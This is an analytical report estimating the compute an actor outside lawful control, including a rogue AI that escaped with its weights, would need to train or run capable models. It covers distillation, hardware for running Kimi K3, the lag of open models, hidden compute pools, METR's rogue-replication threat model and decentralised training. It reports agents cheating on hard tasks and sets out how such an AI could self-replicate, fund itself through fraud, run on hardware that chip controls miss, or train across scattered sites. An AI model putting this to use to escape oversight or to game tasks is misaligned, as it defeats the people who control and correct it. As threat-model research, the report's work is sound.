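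A more recent experiment comes close to measuring the rate for a small actor who relies on public knowledge. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, from September 2026, combined published model recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025 in training runs of up to 10^19 FLOP. Newer data reduced the compute needed for a given score on ten fairly easy benchmarks by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Switching from the 2019 recipe and data to those from 2025 reduced it by a factor of about 15, or 1.57 per year.

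Gundlach and colleagues' figures for small runs imply a similar rate. With rough allowances for better data, the combined saving is about 76-fold over eleven years, or 1.5 times a year. Both estimates leave out post-training and data written by other models, and 10^19 FLOP is less than three hours' work for one H100, so they are better treated as a lower bound than as a forecast for anyone with a real cluster.

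### What the headline rates mix together

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) argues that the apparent agreement among three well-known figures for the speed of algorithmic progress is a coincidence. Ho and colleagues' 2024 study gave a halving time of about 8 months, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei guessed a 4-fold gain a year in 2025, and *The Price of Progress* found a gain of about 3-fold a year. Steven Byrnes, who says he has no experience of training language models, thinks the 2024 study's figure mostly reflects the transformer's growing advantage as developers scaled it up. The figure from *The Price of Progress* concerns the cost of running models, which falls largely because small models learn from ever better large ones.

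He suspects that Amodei's figure counts some gains twice. Suppose a company buys more chips and the share of their capacity in use drops from 60% to 40%, until engineers bring it back to 60%. Amodei might call that a 1.5-fold improvement in methods, but anyone who tracks the growth in chips has already counted it. Engineering gains like this are also limited, because no chip can run above 100% of its capacity.

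Byrnes estimates that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, better learning algorithms have saved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. This excludes gains from data, longer inputs and reinforcement learning. As a check, he used nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2's 2019 performance for about $73 of computing, compared with about $43,000 for the original. He suggests that this 600-fold saving might come from cheaper hardware (6-fold), engineering (2.5-fold), learning algorithms (5-fold) and data (8-fold). Only the last two reduce the FLOP required, together by 40-fold in seven years, or 1.7-fold a year. The split is a guess, but the result is close to the rate in the Dwarkesh Podcast experiment.

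One commenter objected that Gundlach and colleagues had left out many techniques, listing more than a dozen from the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek and Moonshot. These included a training algorithm called Muon, which the commenter credited with a roughly twofold gain. A member of Gundlach's team replied that these techniques fell outside the paper, which covers 2012 to mid-2023. Byrnes had already raised his estimate from 3–5-fold to tenfold after criticism of an earlier draft. Another reader doubted that the 2024 study had the flaw Byrnes described, because its data include many models of different sizes from after 2018, which should in principle make it possible to separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute.

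The objection that matters most for outsiders concerns reinforcement learning. Byrnes puts it in a separate category because he does not think "efficiency" describes it. A commenter replied that it plainly saves compute, since a small model trained this way can match a much larger one that wasn't. If the commenter is right, a rate of 1.5 to 2 leaves out one of the largest recent savings, and much of the method is public.

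### Savings that need a teacher

Better data may be the largest source of savings, as Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*. Developers used to train on raw web pages. They now filter and rewrite text, pay experts to produce it and generate it with other models. Almost anyone can use filtering techniques and public text collections, but text from a stronger model is available only if somebody has already trained that model.

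The savings from distillation depend on someone having already trained a larger model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of Google's BERT model with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, so anyone who had to train both models would have used 103% of BERT's training compute instead of saving more than thirtyfold. Estimates of algorithmic progress usually count only the smaller model's compute, so part of the fall they measure reflects compute that someone else used to train the larger one. Epoch AI also notes that distillation does not give a developer capabilities beyond those of the models it can learn from.

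How much compute a follower can save through distillation depends on how broad a capability it wants. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examined whether laboratories with a tenth of the leaders' compute could keep up. When DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into smaller models, the saving in pre-training compute was several-fold on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and more than a hundredfold on MATH, a set of competition problems. Epoch AI guesses that the saving across a broad range of tasks is several-fold but less than tenfold.

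Shrinking the distilled model weakens some skills more than others. R1 scored 97.3% on MATH and 71.5% on GPQA. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3% and 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 83.9% and 33.8%. A follower who needs one well-defined skill can therefore save far more compute than one who wants a general substitute for the frontier model.

Distillation requires a modest amount of text. The R1 distillation used around 4 billion tokens, and the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Leading laboratories could cut off that source by restricting access to their best models, but they cannot withdraw an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. A rogue AI that escaped with its own weights could serve as its own teacher, though distillation would only reduce the compute it needs to run, not make it more capable.

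Sources disagree about how much today's followers rely on distillation. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the matter, says that Chinese laboratories have stayed close through loopholes in export controls and large-scale distillation of American models. But Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* argues that distillation from closed American models played at most a small part in Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3, which came third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in 2026. Epoch AI also points out that developers usually need to do their own large-scale reinforcement learning to get strong reasoning. A capable follower can apparently do a good deal without distilling a stronger model, but Moonshot has researchers and a large cluster, so this may not hold for someone with little compute.

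Byrnes and a commenter also disagreed about whether distillation saves more compute every year. The commenter thought it gave a one-time gain, after which small models improve only as fast as large ones. Byrnes answered that a better teacher lets a smaller student reach the same score, so the compute needed for that score keeps falling. They can both be right, because an outsider can repeat the saving only by getting a stronger teacher each year. Someone with a single stolen or downloaded model makes the saving once.

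### How long methods stay private

Outsiders cannot directly observe how long the leading laboratories' methods stay secret, so the evidence is how quickly others match their results. OpenAI announced o1, the first of the current reasoning models, in September 2024, and several laboratories followed within months. Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic needed about two weeks. A small academic team that knew only the outlines of the design of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, came close to reproducing it within seven months. The team's version scored 80.3% on a standard accuracy measure, compared with 90.2% for the original.

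Broader comparisons suggest similar delays. Epoch AI found that since 2023 Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year, but the lead has since changed hands 17 times, with a median time in first place of around seven weeks. These figures measure capability, which depends on compute and data as well as algorithms. A company can catch up by finding a different method or using more chips while its rival's method stays secret.

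Some advantages last longer. A commenter on Byrnes's post compared DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, with two open model families from 2023. Gopher reached the same score on a test of common-sense reasoning with roughly a tenth of the compute, so the less well-equipped teams behind the open models had not caught up after two years. Byrnes suspected that data explained the gap, since Gopher's training set included 2.1 terabytes of books and the other two had about 0.1 terabytes. Mertens and colleagues found a 61-fold spread in efficiency between developers, which also suggests that much know-how doesn't spread between them.

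People take methods with them when they change jobs. *Keeping up with the GPTs* finds that some leave OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral AI, but others leave universities for the leading laboratories. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power. An actor in hiding would find it even harder to recruit them. Copying methods also takes compute. MiniMax and another Chinese company, Zhipu AI, still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs. Someone who knows a method only in outline has to allow for this experimental compute, which estimates of training compute leave out.

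### Setting the rate for a small, isolated actor

The central rate of 10 is a sensible starting point for an actor that can carry out runs of 10^23 FLOP or more, follows current research and can learn from each new generation of strong models. A higher rate, towards 50, could be justified if the actor wants only a narrow skill and new teacher models keep appearing.

Without new teachers, a rate of about 3 is more reasonable. This is close to the improvement that all developers shared in Mertens and colleagues' data, but some of those developers will have distilled from others, so 3 may be too high. If the actor is also limited to runs of around 10^20 FLOP or less, the small-scale experiments support 1.5 to 2. For an actor that receives neither new publications nor new models, the rate should start at 1, meaning no yearly fall, and rise only through the actor's own research. These figures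 are judgements, and the step from 10 to 3 rests on less direct evidence than the step from 3 to 2.

One-off savings belong in the starting requirement and not in the yearly rate. If a frontier model took R units of compute, a single distillation or a theft of methods saves a factor d, and new methods reach the actor s years late, then after t years the requirement is about

R / (d × g^(t − s))

for t greater than s. For broad capabilities, d might be 3 to 5 with a good teacher and is 1 without one. An actor with the rate of 10 should not also get a separate factor for distillation, because the measured rate already includes distilled models. For s, seven months is a reasonable guess when the important methods are private, and zero when developers publish them at once.

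The imaginary smugglers, who have a tenth of the chips they need, would wait one year if the compute required fell by a factor of 10 each year, and about 25 months if it fell by a factor of 3. The slower rate applies if they have public methods but no teacher model. Stealing a single model that saves them a factor of 4 would shorten the 25-month wait to 10 months, and a seven-month delay in learning new methods would then lengthen it to 17.

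## Estimating the hardware needed to run a capable model

Smugglers have to wait only if they train their own model instead of running an existing one. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Doing that in three months would require about 1,900 H100s running at 40% of full speed. Two dozen H100s are enough to run its larger successor, Kimi K3.

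### Fitting the model into memory

To run a model quickly, a chip needs the model's parameters, also called weights, in its own fast memory. A byte is eight bits, so

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter / 8

Developers commonly train models with 16 bits per parameter and can then round each parameter to 4 bits, usually with a small loss of quality. At 4 bits, a model with 32 billion parameters takes up 16 GB of memory. It fits on one gaming card such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which has 32 GB and cost less than $2,500 in August 2025.

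Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, most of them stored at 4 bits. By the formula, the weights take up 1.4 TB, which would need 18 chips with the H100's 80 GB of memory. The chip maker AMD (2026), which published instructions for running Kimi K3 when its weights came out in July, put the file at 1.56 TB. The file is larger than the formula predicts because it also contains scaling factors for the 4-bit numbers and keeps some parts of the model at 16 bits. The weights alone would therefore need 20 of these chips.

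A running model also needs memory for the "KV cache", the intermediate results it stores for each token it reads or writes to avoid recomputing them. Epoch AI allowed about 7 GB for this on a gaming card, enough for 8,000 tokens in a typical model, and another 2 GB for software overhead. On those assumptions, the largest model that fits on an RTX 5090 has about 40 billion parameters. But some reasoning models write 20,000 tokens before they finish an answer, which would take about 16 GB of cache and reduce the limit to roughly 25 billion parameters.

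Newer designs need much less working memory. Only 24 of Kimi K3's 93 layers keep a record of every token, and AMD's figures imply about 14 kilobytes per token on each chip, compared with more than 800 kilobytes per token in Epoch AI's example. A text of a million tokens, the longest Kimi K3 accepts, takes up only 14.5 GB per chip.

AMD ran the model on a single server with eight MI355X chips, each with about 309 GB of memory. The weights took up 205 GB per chip and left about 104 GB for everything else. With H100s, an operator could use three servers of eight chips, with a third of the layers on each server. Each chip would then hold about 68 GB of weights and have 12 GB to spare, so 24 H100s is a more realistic estimate than 18.

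A rogue AI might be larger than any open-weight model. Anthropic's Mythos Preview is rumoured to have 10 trillion parameters (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). If so, a 4-bit copy would take up 5 TB and need at least 63 H100s.

### Speed and the number of copies

To write one token, a chip has to read every parameter in use from its memory. This sets a ceiling on speed:

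tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / bytes read per token

An RTX 5090 reads about 1.8 TB per second, so it can run the 16 GB model at no more than about 110 tokens per second, which is far faster than a person types.

Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token, so it uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters at a time. Going by AMD's breakdown of the file, each of the eight chips reads about 27 GB of weights per token. If the text so far is 100,000 tokens long, each chip also reads 1.4 GB of cache. At 8 TB per second, reading both takes 3.6 milliseconds, which caps the speed at about 280 tokens per second. AMD published no speed measurements, and real speeds will be lower because the chips also have to exchange results.

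Arithmetic is hardly a constraint. Each token takes about 2 × 10^11 FLOP, and the chips could process hundreds of thousands of tokens per second if memory could supply the weights fast enough. Operators therefore run many conversations at once, so that the chips read each weight once and use it for all of them. Each conversation is in effect a separate copy of the AI, with its own task and working memory.

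| Copies at once | Data each chip reads per step | Most tokens per second, per copy | Most tokens per second, in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 GB | 280 | 280 |
| 8 | 60 GB | 130 | 1,100 |
| 64 | 236 GB | 34 | 2,200 |

These ceilings assume that every copy has 100,000 tokens of text in memory and that tokens are routed to experts at random. The total grows more slowly than the number of copies because different copies need different experts. With 64 copies, the chips have to read about two thirds of all the experts at each step, and the memory is close to full. If each copy worked on a million tokens, the server could hold at most seven copies.

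The same arithmetic gives the number of copies of a model that a pool of chips could run at once. A group of 24 H100s could hold about 20 copies of Kimi K3, each with 100,000 tokens of text. The hypothetical smugglers' 10,000 chips would make 416 such groups and run about 8,000 copies, at a few tens of tokens per second each.

Someone running only one or two copies may not need AI chips with that much memory. A forum post, *Hosting 3T-Class MoEs (Kimi K3) on Recycled Hardware*, proposes keeping most of the model in the ordinary memory of an older two-processor server and adding graphics cards. Sixteen channels of this memory deliver about 0.4 TB per second, which alone would allow about three tokens per second. If the graphics cards held the roughly 114 GB of the model that every token uses, the maximum would rise to around 16 tokens per second. This is too slow for a business but might be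 enough for an operator with one long task. Controls that track only AI chips would miss most of this hardware.

### How fast the price of a given score falls

*The Price of Progress* measured the cost of running models from market prices. The researchers used the Internet Archive to recover Artificial Analysis' price lists from April 2024 to October 2025. They combined these with Epoch AI's records of how many tokens each model used on three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified (software engineering). Multiplying tokens by price gives the cost of running a model on a benchmark, including the cost of the extra tokens that reasoning models write.

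They kept only the models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. They then fitted an equation in which the logarithm of the cost depends on the score and the date:

ln(cost) = a + b × (transformed score) + c × (time in years)

The cost of reaching a given score falls by a factor of e^(−c) each year. The factor was 5.3 for science (90% interval 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7 for mathematics (5.3 to 25.9). For software engineering it was 4.7, but with only 13 data points the interval was 0.7 to 32, so the cost may not have fallen at all.

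Part of the fall came from cheaper hardware and part from competition between sellers. To remove the effect of competition, the researchers looked separately at open-weight models, which any company can host, so none can charge much more than the chips cost. Prices for these models fell by a factor of 4.6 a year for science and 4.7 for mathematics. The researchers assumed that hardware costs fell by 30% a year, a factor of 1.43. Dividing by this leaves 3.2 and 3.3, which is the basis for the estimate that better algorithms reduce the cost of running a model about threefold a year.

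The estimate depends heavily on including only the best-value models. Including all open-weight models lowers the factor to 1.9 for mathematics and 0.85 for science, which would mean that costs for science rose slightly. The researchers suggest that many developers were optimising for something other than value, such as speed. An outsider can choose the best-value model, so the factor of 3 is more relevant, though the intervals around it run from about 1.4 to 8.

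Distillation may explain much of the fall, as Byrnes argues, and one of the study's results fits that view. The price fell 31-fold a year among models with the highest science scores and 1.7-fold among those with the lowest. The researchers suggest that developers of the stronger models may have used distillation or mixture-of-experts designs more, but did not measure either effect.

Mixture-of-experts designs help a small operator less than you might expect from the prices. They reduce the operations needed but not the memory. Kimi K3, for example, uses less than 4% of its parameters for each token but has to keep all of them ready. A cloud company can spread the cost of that memory over thousands of customers, while someone with a few hidden chips needs all of it to run even one copy.

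Memory requirements have also fallen, at least in some cases. Epoch AI's data include two Alibaba models with nearly the same ECI score. The first, from July 2025, has 235 billion parameters and scored 145.8. The second, from February 2026, has 35 billion and scored 144.9. The memory needed for roughly that score fell nearly sevenfold in seven months. A single pair of models from one company can't establish a rate, but it shows that a capability can move from a server to a gaming card in less than a year.

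Matching last year's capability gets cheaper, but the newest models are still not cheap to run. *The Price of Progress* found that the cost of running the benchmarks stayed flat or rose, because developers kept making models larger and letting them reason for longer.

### How far open models trail the frontier

A forecast of when outsiders will be able to run a model with a given capability should agree with the lags already observed. Researchers usually measure the lag by taking the best open-weight model on a given day and finding how long ago the best closed model was at the same level. Using the ECI, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026, up from three months from 2023 to October 2025. Its test was generous to open models, because it counted one as having caught up if it beat the closed model in at least 5% of resampled versions of the data. Requiring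 a higher score outright would have raised the lag to six months.

More recent results are similar. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index from Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December, the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model was available. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

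The lag has not been shrinking steadily towards zero. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, published in June 2026, Dborin fitted a straight line to the lags on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and the line reached zero on the date in the title. Dborin did not believe the result, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed just under five months throughout. This doubt proved right, as on 3 December Raschka found Claude Fable 5.2 at 368 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 337.

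Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated that open models lagged closed ones by about 4.4 months on long tasks. It used data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of the tasks an AI can complete by how long they take a human. At any given time, closed models could complete tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models.

Several groups have measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking, where a rogue AI's abilities may matter most. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, performed about as well on short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched a model from nearly seven months earlier. The lag had been 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's centre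 for testing AI, also found GLM-5.2's hacking skills similar to those of a model released in February 2026, but judged its overall abilities to be further behind, at the level of GPT-5.2 from December 2025.

By October, the gap between open and closed models in hacking looked wider again. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used a cyber version of the ECI and found that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 scored where the closed frontier had been six to seven months earlier. AISI had warned that its result might not last, because two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made unusually large advances in April that open models had yet to match.

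All these lags are for the best open-weight models, many of which need a server full of AI chips. For models that can run on a single gaming card, Epoch AI's August 2025 study found an average lag of 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis index, about 7.4 on two knowledge tests and 12.4 on LM Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers.

The ECI data allow a rough update. Alibaba's 35-billion-parameter model from February 2026, which would fit on an RTX 5090 at 4 bits, scored 144.9. OpenAI's o3 had passed that level in April 2025, so the lag was about ten months. The score is uncertain by several points. Epoch AI also tested a version running on a company's servers, and a 4-bit copy with little memory left for long reasoning might do worse.

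### Why the true lag may be longer

Developers of open models have a strong incentive to do well on well-known benchmarks. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, and considers small models especially likely to have been tuned for particular benchmarks. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) thinks that the leading Chinese laboratories focus slightly more on benchmarks than their American rivals. He notes that open models are very far behind on unusual tests such as the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. But he calls it naive to attribute open models' success to tuning, since in his experience they are strong models that lose track of long tasks somewhat more often than closed ones.

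Estimates of how far Kimi K3 trails the frontier depend heavily on the test. The pseudonymous writer scaling01 put it about a month and a half behind on the Artificial Analysis index, but a preliminary ECI score put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. It also scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old, on FrontierMath's difficult mathematics problems. Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks included no tests of hacking, biology or chemistry. Using one fixed set of tests for all years does not solve the problem. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) calls this a mistake because every benchmark reflects the period in which it was designed.

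Release dates also understate the lag, because developers have access to models before releasing them. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, and the company announced the model on 7 April. Claude Fable 5, which has nearly the same ECI, followed on 9 June. Dating this level of capability from Fable 5's release therefore starts the count about three and a half months late. This bias matters more for rogue AI than for ordinary competition, because an escaped model could be one its developer has not released.

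Most benchmarks also test short tasks, while an AI acting on its own would have to work for days. AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens for each attempt at a short task and 100 million for each run of a simulated attack. A larger token budget can let a model complete longer tasks. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* describes a test in which researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex 10 million tokens to retry the tasks it had failed. The length of task it could complete with a 50% success rate rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours of expert work.

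A small operator may have the right model but lack the compute to match its measured performance. At advertised prices, though, the cost is modest. AISI estimated that a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The cheapest model was also the weakest, and these prices come from companies that keep their chips busy with work from many customers. AISI's longer lag on simulated attacks is weak evidence because it comes from only a few simulated networks. AISI also could not tell whether the models got stuck for lack of hacking skill or lack of persistence.

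The tests are also biased in the opposite direction, because AISI did not try to get the best possible performance out of the open models. Someone who adapted one to a particular purpose might get better results than the tests suggest.

### Using a lag in a forecast

The time an outsider will have to wait to match today's best model equals the lag measured by looking back only if open and closed models improve at the same steady rate. When the leaders have just made a large advance, the wait is longer than that lag. In July 2026, scaling01 estimated from trend lines that Chinese models were about six months behind on the ECI but would take until March 2027 to match Mythos Preview, 11 months after its announcement. The 90% interval for the matching date ran from late December 2026 to June 2027.

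That forecast may have been too slow. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1 on Raschka's index in November. Fable 5.1 has an ECI of 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), five points above scaling01's estimate for Mythos Preview. But Kimi K3 had looked several months closer to the frontier on an Artificial Analysis index than on the ECI, and the same may be true of K3.1 Pro.

An actor with a server or two of data-centre chips can reasonably expect to wait 4 to 12 months for an open-weight equivalent of today's best released model. The lower end comes from measured lags, and the upper end allows for models being tuned to benchmarks and for sudden advances by the leading developers. For someone with one gaming card, a year is a sensible central guess, though the wait could be considerably longer for equivalent performance on broad or long tasks. Both estimates assume that companies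 keep publishing the weights of their strongest open models.

There is no lag for an AI that escapes with its own weights. It needs only enough memory to hold itself, and any additional chips determine how many copies it can run.

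## Sizing the compute outside lawful control

Nobody can directly count the chips outside lawful control, so a forecast has to assume a size for the pool. Three sizes cover a wide range: one gaming computer, 1,000 H100 equivalents and 10,000 H100 equivalents. Many hobbyists own a gaming computer. In a 2024 analysis, METR thought a self-copying rogue AI would become dangerous at roughly 10,000 H100 equivalents.

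### The pool as a share of the world's chips

Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* puts the world's stock of AI chips at 20.2 million H100 equivalents on 31 March 2026. A pool of 10,000 H100 equivalents would be 0.05% of that stock, and a pool of 1,000 would be 0.005%. A gaming computer with an RTX 5090 has about 0.4 H100 equivalents by peak speed, or about one 50-millionth of the stock.

These shares are upper limits because the total stock has kept growing. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's AI computing power grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that pace, the total would have reached about 38 million by December 2026, and the shares would be roughly half as large.

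Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates such totals from each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. It counts chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, including some still awaiting installation, and does not subtract retired ones. Its Nvidia figures exclude gaming cards, so the stock does not include the gaming computer, which serves only as a comparison.

Most of the individual sales estimates have 90% intervals that span a factor of about two. A 10% error in the world total would amount to 2 million H100 equivalents, 200 times the largest of the three pools, so nobody could find 10,000 missing chips by subtracting the known ones from the total. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only 26% of world capacity. The five big cloud companies own 71% of the stock, so much of the uncatalogued capacity must be theirs, and a chip missing from the public record is usually still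 under lawful control.

Smuggling gives some idea of how many chips can get past one government. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that trade records are consistent with more than $3 billion of chips having entered China in breach of export controls. At $40,000 per H100, including its share of the server, that would buy about 75,000 H100s. Most of the chips are probably used by Chinese companies that the Chinese government can see and stop, in which case they count as sanctioned compute. The figure shows that a leak can be several times larger than 10,000 chips, but not that any rogue actor has that many.

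A single laboratory's fleet is a more useful comparison than the world total. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five leading developers in the data, used about 615,000. A pool of 10,000 H100 equivalents would be 0.6% of OpenAI's compute and 1.6% of SpaceXAI's.

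### METR's threshold and the case against it

METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024) considers AI agents that copy themselves to new machines, earn money and spend it on more compute. It treats a population running on more than 10,000 H100 equivalents as dangerous. METR supposes that the agents capture 5% of the proceeds of email fraud against businesses, which would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. At $30,000 each, 10,000 H100s would cost $300 million before servers, buildings and electricity, which is of the same order of magnitude as the assumed annual income. With a much smaller share of the fraud, the agents would remain well below the 10,000 H100 threshold for years.

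METR found no decisive barrier to replication on this scale, but several lesser obstacles could together still make it unlikely. If there were four independent obstacles and each stopped half the attempts that reached it, only about 6% would succeed. Software that can copy itself may get to try many times, though. METR's researchers disagreed about how likely large-scale replication was, and the 5% is a supposition, not a forecast. Nobody has observed a rogue AI competing with human criminals or facing the defences that banks and police would put up once they noticed it.

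The threshold is also dated. Epoch AI estimates that the world stock of AI compute tripled in 2025 alone, so the share represented by 10,000 H100 equivalents has fallen by more than two-thirds since METR wrote. But the same chips can now run much better models. Whether the threshold should have risen or fallen since 2024 depends on whether the danger comes from what the agents can do or from how their capabilities compare with everyone else's.

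METR has since studied whether AI systems could already start "rogue deployments" inside AI companies. *Landmark new METR report*, published by 80,000 Hours in May 2026, discusses this work. METR found that agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks, often flagrantly. 80,000 Hours sees a possible motive for rogue deployments here, since training rewards models for appearing to have solved a problem, and more compute could help them do that. Company chips that a model used unnoticed would count as compute outside lawful control, and OpenAI's fleet is so large that a negligible share of it would meet METR's threshold.

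Participants in a LessWrong discussion of autonomous replication gave two reasons to be less worried. Rogue agents would struggle to compete with lawful actors who hold many more GPUs (graphics processors, the most common kind of AI chip), and the agents would become easier to find as they grew.

The numbers support the first reason, at least as a matter of proportion. The world's total stock outnumbers a pool of 10,000 by about 2,000 to 1, and OpenAI's stock alone outnumbers it by 174 to 1. But Epoch AI found that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about evenly between research and serving customers, so very little of it was free to use against an adversary. The disadvantage matters most in open competition, such as selling services or developing better models, and less for fraud, which doesn't require outspending OpenAI.

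The second reason also holds up fairly well. OpenAI's fleet drew about 1.9 gigawatts, or 1.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent. At that rate, 10,000 H100 equivalents would draw about 11 megawatts, as much as 8,600 average American homes, while one gaming computer draws less than a kettle. The objection is strongest against a single large cluster, which is what someone training a large model would want.

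### Why training needs fast links

Counting H100 equivalents treats chips as interchangeable, which is nearly true for running a model. A group of chips that together hold the model's weights can run many copies of the AI at once. Chips within a group constantly exchange results, but separate groups can work on separate tasks without being connected. A pool scattered over a hundred places can therefore run about as many copies as the same pool in one building, as long as each place has enough chips to hold the model.

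Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* explains that the chips in a training run analyse a batch of data, make a small improvement to the model's weights and share that update with one another before starting the next batch. They do this several times a second, so developers have traditionally put all the chips for a run in one data centre with very fast connections. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that this has made compute an attractive target for regulation, since such sites are easy to detect and few organisations own them. The paper describes two exceptions, in which large companies spread a run across several of their own sites or volunteers train a model together over the internet.

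The usual method, data parallelism, gives every site a full copy of the model and a different part of each batch. After every batch, the sites have to exchange their updates, which contain one number for each parameter. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out how long this would take for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, over a home connection that uploads 60 megabits per second. With 32 bits per number, sent once in each direction, one exchange takes

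2 × 671 billion × 32 bits / 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days

DeepSeek-V3 needed about 235,000 updates, so the exchanges alone would take 5,000 years.

### Reducing the traffic

The most important remedy is to exchange updates less often. In a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model on as many as 500 batches before the sites combine their changes. This cuts the traffic by a factor of up to 500, which would reduce the 5,000 years to ten. Sites can also round each number in the update to 4 bits instead of 32, which would cut the ten years to about 15 months.

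Sites can save more bandwidth by sending only the largest changes. Each site keeps a record of what it left out and adds it to a later update, so the information arrives late but is not lost. A variant called Streaming DiLoCo exchanges one part of the model at a time while the chips continue to train, so they spend less time waiting. Researchers have tested most of these methods separately or in small combinations, and it is unclear how far the savings would multiply in a very large run.

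Training becomes less efficient when sites communicate less, because their copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one site to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the training compute, so a run would need 1.5 times as much to compensate. If every further eightfold increase in sites multiplied the requirement by another 1.5, a run across 10,000 sites would need six times the compute of a centralised one, though this is a long extrapolation from eight sites.

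Data parallelism also requires every site to hold the entire model. Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B*, a post by a company that trains models this way, points out that the smallest participant's memory therefore limits model size. The alternative is to divide the model's layers among the machines, with each passing its results to the next, so that machines with little memory can contribute. Doubling the width of such a model doubles the traffic but quadruples the arithmetic, so slow links matter less for larger models. Pluralis, another company in the field, compressed the results passed between machines by up to 100 times and trained an 8-billion-parameter model.

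Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across scattered machines than the rest of training. Most of the work is running the model to produce many attempts at a task, and machines can do this with a copy that is a few updates old. For INTELLECT-2, the company Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model, and the machines producing attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the weights. So a scattered pool of machines that starts from a downloaded model could do a larger part of today's post-training than such pools' record in pre-training suggests.

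### The largest models trained over the internet

INTELLECT-1, a 2024 model from Prime Intellect, has 10 billion parameters and was trained with 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Its participants alternated between training separately for about 38 minutes and exchanging updates for 7 minutes. Epoch AI estimates that it would score about 98 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, close to the score of a centrally trained model that used similar compute at around the same time. Distributed training therefore reduced its quality only modestly, but the model was far weaker than Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 in November 2026.

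Covenant-72B, finished in 2026, has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Multiplying parameters by tokens and by 6 gives 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, eight times the compute of INTELLECT-1. Its developers found that it performs about as well as models trained centrally with similar or more compute.

Macrocosmos' Orion-100B is now the largest decentralised model by parameter count, with 100 billion. According to TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training*, the run used 48 of Nvidia's older A100 chips in five American data centres and reached about 65% of the speed of centralised training. It almost certainly did not use the most compute, although the cryptocurrency news site calls it the largest run of its kind. At full speed, 48 A100s perform about 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP a day, so they would need a year to match Covenant-72B, and longer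 at realistic speeds. A rival company, 0G, says its method scales to 107 billion parameters, but describes it as a training framework, not a downloadable model.

The largest training run with a public estimate is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Covenant-72B used about a thousandth of that. The compute gap between Covenant-72B and today's frontier models is probably larger, because the leading companies have released much stronger models since Grok 4 without disclosing their compute.

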